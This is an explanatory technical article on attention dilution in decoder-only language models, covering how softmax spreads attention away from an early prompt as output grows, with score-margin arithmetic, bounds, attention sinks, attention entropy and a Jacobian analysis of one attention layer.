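# Attention dilution in decoder-only language models: why an early input loses influence as the output grows, and how this is measured

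## What is attention dilution?

Attention dilution is the fall in the share of attention that a language model gives to an early passage as the text after it grows longer. It affects decoder-only language models, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen. These models process the user's text and their own output as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every step, the model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens so far, so each token it writes takes some attention that could have gone to the user's text.

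That early text is usually the important part, such as an instruction, a document to summarise, a sentence to translate, or sometimes an image. If it loses influence as the answer grows, long answers should follow their instructions or source less closely. It is much harder to establish whether this happens, and whether dilution is the cause, than to establish that attention to the early text falls. Below, *input* means the early text, and *continuation* means the tokens after it, whether the model wrote them or an experimenter supplied them.

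### How a decoder-only model reads its input

Suppose a model is translating a German text of 100 tokens into English, ignoring the few tokens of the instruction. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the original Transformer, the network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Its value at one token after a given layer is the token's *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the newest token into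 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

A layer consists of a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and attention, which moves information from one token to another. Any information from the German text that affects the English text must therefore pass through attention.

At token $i$, with hidden state $h_i$, attention begins by computing three vectors with learned matrices: a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. (Current models first rescale $h_i$ to a standard length, which the formulas here leave out.) Then

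$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The *attention score* $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with $d_k$, which would slow training. Softmax turns the scores into *attention weights* $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one for each query. The output $z_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, and the layer multiplies it by one more matrix before adding it to the residual stream at token $i$.

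Summing the weights on the 100 German tokens gives the *attention mass* on the input:

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{100} a_{ij} .$$

Attention dilution is the fall of $A_i$ as $i$ grows. The newest query's attention weights have a fixed total, which is spread over 150 tokens once the model has written 50 English tokens and over 1,000 once it has written 900. If all scores were equal, the German text's share would fall from two thirds to a tenth. Scores in trained models are far from equal, so the actual share has to be measured. Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own matrices, so the share varies across heads and layers. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. A figure such as "the prompt receives 5% of the attention" is therefore always an average over some choice of heads, layers and queries.

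The sums above stop at $i$ because the *causal mask* sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The German tokens therefore cannot attend to the English ones, and their hidden states do not change as the translation grows.

Attention has no built-in representation of word order, so models add a *position encoding*. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Distance may therefore reduce an early input's weight, independently of the number of tokens that share the attention.

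*Teacher forcing* means feeding the model a ready-made continuation instead of its own. Developers train models this way because a network can process all positions of a known text in parallel. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, uses it as an experimental control, putting the same human-written continuation after two different prompts and comparing the hidden states along it. Any difference must then come from the prompt.

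### One softmax or two

Vaswani and colleagues designed the original Transformer for translation. Unlike a decoder-only model, it has an *encoder* that processes the German text and a separate *decoder* that writes the English. Each decoder layer has two attention steps, the first of which covers the English tokens written so far. The second takes its queries from the English side but its keys and values only from the encoder's output, so its softmax has 100 terms at both the 50th and the 900th English token. The attention mass on the input in this second step is therefore always one, and the continuation cannot dilute it.

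An encoder-decoder model protects the input's share of one softmax, but this does not automatically protect its influence on the translation. The cross-attention step can put most of its weight on German tokens that carry little information, and its output is only one of several additions to the residual stream.

A decoder-only model has no encoder and no separate attention step, so a single softmax covers the German and English together. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the field's move to this design mostly to the success of the GPT models, rather than to any lack of capability in encoder-decoder models. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the decoder-only models used computation more efficiently during pretraining. After instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired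 with good responses), the encoder-decoder models performed about as well and were more efficient to run.

The two layouts also differ in ways unrelated to dilution. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), a paper on machine translation, lists several. A decoder-only model uses the same weights for input and output. Its output tokens attend to the input's hidden states at every layer, while the decoder in a standard encoder-decoder model attends only to the encoder's top layer. The causal mask also prevents earlier German tokens from attending to later ones. A gap in translation quality between the layouts could come from any of these differences.

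### Where the name comes from

*Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, April 2023) named the "attention degeneration problem", in which less and less attention goes to the source text as the model generates more text. The paper offered it as an explanation for why decoder-only models trailed encoder-decoder models in translation, and supported it with a bound on how strongly the output of one attention layer responds to the source.

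Other groups found the same property of softmax while working on different problems. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item, but on larger sets the weights spread out towards uniform. The paper proves that the weights must eventually "disperse" in this way as sets grow, if the scores stay within fixed bounds. It credits Yan and colleagues with seeing similar patterns in 2020. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls the effect "attention fading" and explains that it happens because the numerator of a softmax weight does not depend on context length, while the denominator gains a term with every token.

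The definition closest to the one at the top of this section comes from *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies short prefixes that steer a model towards a topic or sentiment. It defines attention dilution as the steady decrease of the total attention weight on a fixed-length prefix as the sequence grows. By 2026, papers were using the different names interchangeably. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses both "attention dilution" and "softmax dispersion" for one effect in long-context search, and *TabICLv2* (2026), on models for tabular data, groups the work of Veličković and of Nakanishi under "attention fading". *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) applies "attention dilution" to reasoning models, whose long intermediate text competes with the user's request for attention.

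Treating dilution, dispersion and fading as synonyms is mostly harmless, but dilution can happen without the other two. Dispersion and fading mean that the attention distribution flattens and its largest single weight shrinks, while dilution means that a group of tokens loses its share of the attention. For example, a head that puts 95% of its weight on the previous token has a sharp distribution, but late in the translation it gives the German text almost no weight.

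*FOCUSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "attention dilution", but for a problem that has little to do with growing length. In that paper, it means that tokens with content receive too little attention because other tokens hold a privileged position. These other tokens are mainly *attention sinks*, which receive a lot of attention while carrying little content and are usually the first in the sequence. In one 4,096-token sample under ordinary fine-tuning, five tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while the system prompt, user prompt and tool responses together received 13.5%. Sinks also make it harder to measure the dilution that comes with growing length. If the sink is the first token of the input, a researcher who sums the weights over the whole input will count the sink's weight as attention to the input's content.

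Attention dilution is different from running out of *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds the window, the software around the model has to drop or condense something, often the oldest messages, and removed tokens receive no attention at all. Dilution happens while every token is still in place. Xiang measured how prompts fade over at most 1,920 continuation tokens in models with a 2,048-token window, so no text had been removed. A larger window keeps text from being removed but leaves room for more dilution. Pei and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-7B accepts 128,000 tokens yet already struggles with reasoning tasks at 4,000 to 32,000. Truncation cannot explain that gap, but dilution is only one possible explanation.

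### Less attention, less influence, worse output

Fu and colleagues originally argued that the source gets less attention, that the model's computation therefore depends less on the source, and that the model therefore invents content or stops too early. Later papers often make the same argument in a sentence or two. Each step can fail, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Attention is the easiest to check, because a researcher can read the weights directly out of the model.

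An input's influence is how much the model's hidden states or next-token probabilities change when the input changes. In the translation example, it can be measured by swapping one German word while holding the English text fixed. Attention weights are an unreliable measure of influence, partly because of attention sinks and partly because information can also travel indirectly. An early English token already carries some information from the German text, and a later token can get that information by attending to the English token instead of the German. Xiang calls this *relay*, as opposed to the *direct path* from the input. In Pythia-160m, a small open model with published training checkpoints, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence fell only between about steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Before then, the weights did not capture relay, and afterward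 they were dominated by sinks.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports another case of the same mismatch. The study adapted a model to a task by placing learned vectors in its context. In one version, the attention mass on those vectors peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 in the last layer. Blocking access to the vectors returned accuracy to the level of the unadapted model, although the low attention in the last layer would on its own suggest that the model had largely stopped using them. The paper therefore calls its attention profiles "descriptive" and treats the blocking experiment as the test of whether the model relies on the vectors.

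Whether a loss of influence does harm depends on whether the next token requires information that only the input contains. After 300 tokens of English output, the model can continue in English without relying on the prompt, because the output already shows which language to use. Xiang found this pattern when models wrote freely. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text, but one-word details, paraphrases and differences of genre had become undetectable. When the continuation was held fixed, the trace of the prompt's language in the hidden states faded about as fast as the trace of a one-word change. In a translation from German, by contrast, the model still needs the input when it reaches the last sentence, because that sentence's content appears nowhere else.

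Errors late in an output also have other possible causes. An early mistake can lead to more mistakes, the end of a text may simply be harder than its beginning, and the output may run past the lengths the model saw in training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the attention mass on the steering prefix fell roughly in inverse proportion to length as the models wrote. Control over the output also weakened. In 512-token texts, relevance to the requested sentiment was 92.5% in the first half and 74.9% in the second, compared with 94.3% and 91.8% in 256-token texts. Dilution would make attention and control fall together, but so would any other process that makes text drift with length. As a stronger test, Yang and colleagues raised the attention on the prefix, and control improved across the steering methods they tried. This still doesn't settle the cause, because extra attention to an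 instruction might improve adherence whatever had caused the drift.

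## Why does the input's share of attention fall as the output grows?

All tokens share a fixed total of attention, so how much the input loses depends on the number of output tokens and on how far the input's attention scores exceed theirs.

### Token counts and score margins

Take an input of $N$ tokens followed by $i$ continuation tokens, and suppose that a query gives them all the same score. Every token then receives a weight of $1/(N+i)$, so the attention mass on the input is

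$$A = \frac{N}{N+i}.$$

Trained heads score some tokens above others. If every input token scores $m$ higher than every continuation token, softmax makes its weight $e^m$ times as large as theirs, and

$$A = \frac{N e^m}{N e^m + i}.$$

For the German text of 100 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

| Score margin $m$ | After 100 English tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
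| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |

A constant margin delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. The input's share drops to half when $i = N e^m$. For $N = 100$, that is 100 tokens with no margin, about 740 with a margin of 2 and about 298,000 with a margin of 8. Well beyond that length, the share is roughly $N e^m / i$, so doubling the continuation roughly halves the share.

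Real scores vary within the input and within the continuation, but the formula still holds exactly if $e^m$ is the average of $e^s$ over the input tokens divided by its average over the continuation tokens. Researchers can measure this margin $m$, which may differ from one query to the next. This separates dilution from other causes fairly cleanly, because dilution changes the input's share through the count $i$, while everything else acts through $m$.

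The input's share need not fall at every step. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) restates a proof that inserting a token strictly lowers every other softmax weight if the other scores stay fixed. But during generation, each new token brings a new query with new scores. When a German-to-English translation reaches a new German sentence, a head that tracks the source may score that sentence highly enough to outweigh the extra English tokens.

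A query often needs one particular token rather than the whole input. If $n$ other tokens have equal scores and that token's score is higher by a margin $m$, it gets $e^m/(e^m+n)$ of the attention. To get half the attention, it needs a margin of $\ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 other tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. The required margin grows slowly, but nothing in softmax makes the actual margin grow with it.

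### A ceiling for bounded scores

A simple argument shows that no fixed set of weights can hold off dilution forever. Suppose that all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, and that a query sees $n$ tokens. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^B$. The denominator has $n$ terms of at least $e^{-B}$ each, so it is at least $n e^{-B}$. One token therefore gets at most $e^{2B}/n$, and a group of $P$ tokens gets at most

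$$\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{n}.$$

Xiang proves this inequality and explains why scores have such a bound in most current models. The model rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before computing queries and keys. The learned matrices can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, and rotary position encoding rotates vectors without changing their length. Queries and keys therefore have a maximum length, which limits their dot product. If the input has a fixed number of tokens, its share of attention must approach zero as the output grows, however strongly a head has learned to favour it.

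Veličković and colleagues prove a matching lower limit. If $\delta$ is the spread between the highest and lowest score, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They extend the result to whole transformers, in which a token's query and key may depend on all the other tokens. Their theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, attention over the full sequence and a non-zero temperature (the number that divides scores before softmax). The theorem therefore doesn't cover a head that attends only to a window of recent tokens, but such a head gives no weight to an input outside its window.

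The ceiling can be calculated with $e^{\delta}$ in place of $e^{2B}$, so how soon it matters depends on the spread $\delta$. In an untrained Pythia-160m, Xiang measured a median spread of about 2, at which the ceiling for a 100-token prompt drops below 100% once the context passes about 740 tokens. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, and at that spread the ceiling doesn't drop below 100% until the context passes more than two billion tokens. In the deep layers, the smallest weights were too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so Xiang could only report that the spread was at least 69.

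Veličković and colleagues found much narrower spreads in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, and the largest spreads were 14.78 and 32.74. At a spread of 5.69, no single token can hold more than about 7% of the attention in a context of 4,000 tokens. At 14.78, the calculated limit for one token stays above 100% until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens, so it places no restriction on shorter contexts.

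The bound establishes what happens in the limit but gives little information about a context of a few thousand tokens, partly because the spread is a worst-case quantity that a single very low-scoring token can inflate. At those lengths, the input's share depends on the margins that heads have learned.

### How large a margin do heads learn?

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied this with the simple task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. They analysed a one-layer network that in effect takes a weighted vote, giving the first symbol a weight of $e^c$ and every other token a weight of 1. If the other $n-1$ tokens all count against the first symbol, the network is right only when $e^c > n-1$, so the margin $c$ must exceed $\ln(n-1)$. Training on strings up to some length therefore rewards a margin large enough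 for that length, which may be too small for longer strings.

Chiang and Cholak observed this in small transformers they trained. Those trained on strings of length 10 did little better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first symbol received in the long test strings. These were encoder networks, but the arithmetic is the same for the newest token of a decoder-only model, which also attends to the whole sequence.

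A signal can survive a small share of attention, because the harm depends on what the other tokens contribute to the average. In the same paper, Chiang and Cholak also built a transformer by hand that solved the task perfectly at every length they tested, up to 1,000, although its attention to the first symbol shrank towards zero. The other tokens' value vectors were exactly zero in the entries that mattered, so they weakened the signal without adding anything that could outweigh it. The output probability drifted towards one half, but layer normalisation, the rescaling step inside transformers, could in principle restore the confidence. Chiang and Cholak consider exact zeros unlikely in a network that learns its own weights.

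Veličković and colleagues got a similar result with their attention head for finding the largest item in a set. The head was trained on sets of up to 16 items, and its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. They suggest that training doesn't produce ever larger margins because, once a head puts nearly all its weight on the right item, the gradient that would push the other scores lower may vanish. In both experiments the failures came at lengths beyond those in training, so they are weaker evidence about how a model behaves at lengths it was trained on.

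Assuming that competing tokens have equal scores is also a simplification, because longer sequences contain more extreme scores. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model one decisive piece of evidence among $N$ distractors. The distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, while the evidence's score cannot exceed a fixed cap. As $N$ grows, the highest distractor score rises roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. They also assume that accuracy is no better than a baseline once the evidence's attention weight falls below a threshold. The cap must therefore rise at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ to keep accuracy above the baseline.

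With $\sigma = 1$, that expression is 3.0 for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000. These values are well below the $\ln N$ needed against distractors with equal scores, because the proof counts only the strongest distractor. For large $N$, the sum of $e^s$ over the distractors is close to $N e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the evidence needs a score of about $\ln N + \sigma^2/2$ to hold half the attention, or 9.7 for 10,000 distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues mention this build-up in the denominator as another cause of failure. Their square-root rate is a necessary condition, but meeting it may still leave the evidence with very little attention.

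Their $N$ is an "effective" count that includes only tokens with a realistic chance of scoring near the evidence, so it can be far smaller than the context length. A thousand generated tokens may add many effective distractors if they paraphrase the source, but few if they are on another subject. The independence assumption is doubtful for real text, where names and phrases recur. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) replaces it with clusters of distractors whose scores are correlated, ranging from fully independent to exact duplicates.

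Other theorists disagree about how much a model would have to multiply all its scores to stay selective as $n$ grows. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, list proposals from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$ and trace the differences to how many other scores lie close to the top one. When scores are normally distributed, the gaps between the highest ones shrink as the context grows, which leads to $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) explains that geometric models lead to $\log n$ instead.

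Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, get a power of $n$ by placing keys at random on a sphere. They attribute the different laws to different score geometries and see no real contradiction between them. They also confirm that, without rescaling, even a key whose score exceeds the rest by a constant margin gets a weight of order $1/n$. Softmax therefore explains why the share falls, but how fast it falls depends on the scores of the particular model and text.

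### Recency bias, attention sinks and similar text

An early input can also lose attention because it is far away, an effect called recency bias. The position encoding ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score, which Vasylenko and colleagues describe as a smooth preference for recent tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a token 1,000 positions back has its softmax numerator multiplied by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The same penalty shrinks the numerators of old continuation tokens, so the continuation's total levels off while the input's share of attention keeps falling exponentially.

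Rotary encoding has no such fixed penalty, but heads can learn to use it for short-range attention. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that some heads in Gemma 7B use the fastest rotations to attend to the current or previous token. Soon after the output begins, such a head gives the input almost no attention, and this changes little as the output grows. Averaging it with heads that do attend to the input lowers the overall share for a reason unrelated to length.

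Attention sinks are a separate complication. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found them across decoder-only language models, including small ones, and even when the input was a random sequence of tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is much shorter than other keys, but it gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The token's value vector is also short, so it adds little to the head's output. Because of the causal mask, this token can attend only to itself.

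Attention sinks form during pretraining, after the model has trained effectively on enough data. Gu and colleagues found them less pronounced with small learning rates and more pronounced with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They attribute sinks at least partly to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, which means a head must assign its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. When they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they prevent too much information from mixing between tokens.

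The share of attention that sinks take varies widely. In the sample from Pei and colleagues, a handful of tokens took nearly a third of the attention. In Pythia-160m, the first token's share was at most 0.3% through training step 1,000, but by then the prompt's influence was already fading along the continuation. Xiang concludes that sinks did not initially cause the fading in that model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also reports that its sink measure usually falls as sequences get longer.

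An attention sink lowers the input's share of attention and makes that share fall more slowly as the output grows. Suppose a start marker precedes the 100 German tokens and scores 7.6 higher than every other token, all of which score the same. The marker then has as much weight as about 2,000 ordinary tokens. The German text gets 4.5% of the attention after 100 English tokens, 3.2% after 1,000 and 0.8% after 10,000, compared with 50%, 9% and 1% without the marker. The fall is slower because each new token adds proportionally less to a total that already includes the marker's weight. If a researcher counted the marker as part of the input, the input's measured share would be 95%, 68% and 17%.

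Generated text may also resemble the current query more than the input does. An English token in the middle of a translation shares its language, and often its topic and phrasing, with the English before it. For a head that matches on those features, the German text's margin could be negative. At $m=-2$, its share would be 12% after 100 English tokens and 1.3% after 1,000. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) points out that, in retrieval, the exponential in softmax also allows a group of similar passages to draw more attention together than the right passage does, even when each scores lower. A head that matches meaning across languages could favour the German text instead, so the direction of this effect has to be measured.

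### Attention entropy

Researchers often summarise how widely a query spreads its attention with a single number, the *attention entropy*:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ of the attention weights, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), is zero when one token gets all the attention and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. The quantity $e^{H}$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. Vasylenko and colleagues define "complete dispersion" as the case in which $H/\ln n$ approaches 1 as the sequence grows, and prove that softmax with bounded scores always produces it.

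Hu and colleagues measured attention entropy in a 345-million-parameter decoder-only model with full attention, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Averaged over layers and heads, entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K tokens to 7.07 at 64K. The effective number of attended tokens therefore rose from about 85 to about 1,180, a 14-fold increase for a context eight times as long. The increase would have been eightfold if each query had spread its attention over the same fraction of the context. One would expect the extra spread if heads that had concentrated on a few tokens lost that focus, though attention scores may also change at lengths not seen in training. Attention was still far from uniform at 64K, where $H/\ln n$ was about 0.64, up from 0.49 at 8K; uniform attention would give 1.

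The comparison was well controlled because each longer test sequence ended in the same 8K tokens as the shorter one, with more text added in front, and the queries were always the last 16 tokens. The position encoding, called HoPE, keeps only the faster rotations of the rotary scheme. The choice of encoding matters because a matching model with standard rotary encoding failed completely at 16K on three retrieval tasks, and adjusting both its rotations and the sharpness of its attention recovered much of the loss. But the added text came before everything else, so the experiment shows attention spreading out in general and doesn't track the share of a fixed early input as output accumulates after it.

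To test whether the spreading did harm, Hu and colleagues left the trained weights unchanged but multiplied the queries beyond position 8,192 by a factor that grows with the logarithm of position, reaching about 1.2 at 64K. This roughly halved the change in entropy at 64K, from 2.64 to 1.31 nats. At 32K, accuracy rose from 75% to 100% on finding a single planted fact, and from 4% to 97% on finding the right one among several similar keys. Accuracy on tracing a chain of variable assignments rose only from 5% to 18%, compared with 54% at 8K without scaling.

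For the first two tasks, this is good evidence that overly flat attention was a large part of the problem, at least in a small model at four times its training length. But stable entropy did not guarantee good retrieval. Hu and colleagues also tested Native Sparse Attention, a design in which each query selects a fixed number of text blocks to read closely. Its entropy changed by only 0.31 nats at 64K, yet its accuracy on the single planted fact fell from 89% at 8K to 25% at 32K. Its attention stayed about as concentrated as before, but increasingly on the wrong blocks. Between 8K and 32K, the share of test cases in which any layer gave the block containing the fact the top rank fell from 29% to 6%.

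## What does the Jacobian say about one attention layer?

A smaller share of attention matters only if it reduces the input's effect on what the model computes. This is easiest to check in a single attention layer, where calculus gives the exact effect of a small change in one input vector. Fu and colleagues based their original argument on this calculation. In it, an input token's influence is its attention weight multiplied by a second factor, which can grow while the weight shrinks.

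### Measuring influence with a derivative

A function that turns one list of numbers into another has a derivative for every pair of output and input entries. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that contains them all. For example, the function $f(a,b) = (a^2,\ b/2)$ has this Jacobian at $a=2$, $b=1$:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2a&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $a$ rises by 0.01, the first output rises from 4 to 4.0401, about four times as much. If $b$ rises by 0.01, the second output rises by only 0.005. If both change slightly, the ratio of output change to input change is between 0.5 and 4. The *norm* of the Jacobian is the largest such ratio for any direction of change, so here it is 4. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses the same norm, which equals the matrix's largest singular value when changes are measured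 by Euclidean length.

Fu and colleagues define the *sensitivity* of an attention output to an input vector as

$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_{ij} \rVert = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th input token as it enters the layer, and $z_i$ is the attention output at the $i$-th continuation token.The paper's first proposition connects this definition to an experiment. If a perturbation $\Delta x_j$ changes the output by $\Delta z_i$, then

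$$\frac{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}{\lVert \Delta x_j \rVert} \le \lVert J_{ij} \rVert + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the perturbation shrinks. In the example above, the error is the 0.01 by which the ratio 4.01 exceeds the norm of 4. For larger changes the error can be substantial: raising $a$ from 2 to 3 changes the output by 5. Replacing one German word with another is also a large change, so sensitivity may misjudge its effect. This is one reason why measures of influence can disagree, as a later section discusses.

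### The value path and the weight path

To find $J_{ij}$, let $y_i$ be the vector of the continuation token that supplies the query, and write $p_{ij}$ for the attention weight that earlier sections called $a_{ij}$. Combine the query and key matrices into a single matrix $A$, and call the value matrix $W$. In this notation, the attention score and the head's output are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_j^\top A\, y_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad z_i = W^\top \sum_k p_{ik}\, x_k .$$

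In the cross-attention of an encoder-decoder model, $k$ runs over the $N$ input tokens. In a decoder-only model, $k$ also runs over the $i$ continuation tokens, so $x_k$ can be the vector of an input token or a continuation token.

A small change in $x_j$ reaches $z_i$ in two ways. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (Hankemeier and Schilling, 2026), a paper on traffic forecasting, calls them the value path and the weight path. On the value path, the attention weights stay fixed and token $j$ contributes a different vector. This part of the Jacobian is $p_{ij}W^\top$.

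On the weight path, the change in $x_j$ alters the token's score, and softmax then redistributes the attention. This takes three steps:

- The score $s_{ij}$ changes by $(A y_i)^\top \Delta x_j/\sqrt d$. The other scores for this query stay the same, because $y_i$ and the other tokens' vectors do not change.
- For each unit of increase in $s_{ij}$, token $j$ gains weight at a rate of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, and every other token $k$ loses weight at a rate of $p_{ij}p_{ik}$.
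- Multiplying these gains and losses by the tokens' vectors and adding them up gives $p_{ij}(x_j - \bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i = \sum_k p_{ik}x_k$ is the attention-weighted average of all the vectors.

Adding the two paths gives

$$J_{ij} = p_{ij}\, W^\top\left[\, I + \frac{(x_j-\bar x_i)(A y_i)^\top}{\sqrt d}\,\right].$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the value path and the second term from the weight path. A higher score for token $j$ moves the average towards $x_j$, so the weight path has no effect if $x_j$ already equals the average.

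Kim and colleagues derived a less compact version, which Fu and colleagues took as their starting point. In *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, Do and Thai (2026) also obtained the compact form, with an extra term for a token that attends to itself. That term is absent here because the input token and the query token are different. Rotary position encoding makes $A$ depend on the distance between the two tokens, but the derivation is otherwise the same.

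### Sensitivity can rise while attention falls

The attention weight multiplies both paths, so a token with no attention has no direct influence on the output. The bracket can still make two tokens with equal weights differ greatly in influence. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the norm of the bracket differs by at most 1 from

$$\frac{\lVert x_j-\bar x_i\rVert\,\lVert A y_i\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

The factor is therefore large when a token's vector is far from the average of the vectors the query attends to and the query responds strongly to changes in keys.

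A small constructed case shows what this can do. Suppose that the input is a single token, followed by $n$ continuation tokens that all share one vector. Let the input token differ from them only in the direction of $A y_i$, let its score exceed theirs by 8, and let $W$ be the identity. The norm of the bracket is then $1 + 8(1-p_{ij})$, which gives the following values:

| Continuation tokens | Attention weight of the input | Norm of the bracket | Sensitivity |
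|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 8.8 | 0.25 |

The input token's attention weight falls throughout, but sensitivity rises to a peak of about 2.5 near 2,300 continuation tokens before it declines. When the input token holds nearly all the attention, a small change in its score barely affects the weights. As continuation tokens accumulate, the same change shifts more attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the Jacobian of softmax alone has a norm of at most one half, and that this norm is small when attention is either concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many.

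In cross-attention, the same input token would always have a weight of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. The decoder-only layer is more sensitive than that until the continuation reaches about 21,000 tokens, so dilution does not necessarily make the layer less sensitive to the input. Near peak sensitivity, however, a small change in the input token can shift much of the attention to other tokens, which makes the output unstable without making it more informative about the input.

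The size of the bracket for real input tokens is less clear. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, construct an extreme case in which one token opposes a huge cluster of identical ones. The lone token has about half the attention, and its sensitivity is roughly $\tfrac12(1+g)$, where $g$ depends on the size of the vectors and on the matrix $A$. They estimate that $g$ is between about 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. But the construction needs around $e^{2g}$ tokens, far more than any context can hold, so these figures do not describe ordinary text.

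Do and Thai provide evidence that the weight path matters in trained models. In their tests on four transformer architectures, full attention amplified some perturbations that the value path alone would shrink. But they followed a token's own representation through a block, where a change in the token also changes its query. The effect of a distant input token on a later query could be much weaker.

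The same calculation works for the input as a whole. If every input vector moves by the same small amount, the value path contributes in proportion to $M_i$, the attention mass on the input (earlier written $A_i$). The weight path contributes in proportion to $M_i(1-M_i)$ and to the difference between the attention-weighted averages of the input vectors and the continuation vectors. If the input has all the attention, moving its vectors together changes no weights, so only the value path remains. Once $M_i$ is small, both contributions fall roughly in proportion to it, provided the average vectors stay about the same.

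### The theorem of Fu and colleagues

Fu and colleagues wanted to show that sensitivity falls as the continuation grows. Their Theorem 3.3 compares cross-attention with attention over the concatenated input and continuation, using the same parameters for both. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it states that

$$\lVert J^{\text{enc}}_{ij}\rVert \le C\left(\frac1N+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert J^{\text{dec}}_{ij}\rVert \le C\left(\frac1{N+i}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}\right),$$

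each with probability at least $1-\delta^2$. The theorem assumes limits on the norms of the matrices involved, and these limits determine the constant $C$.

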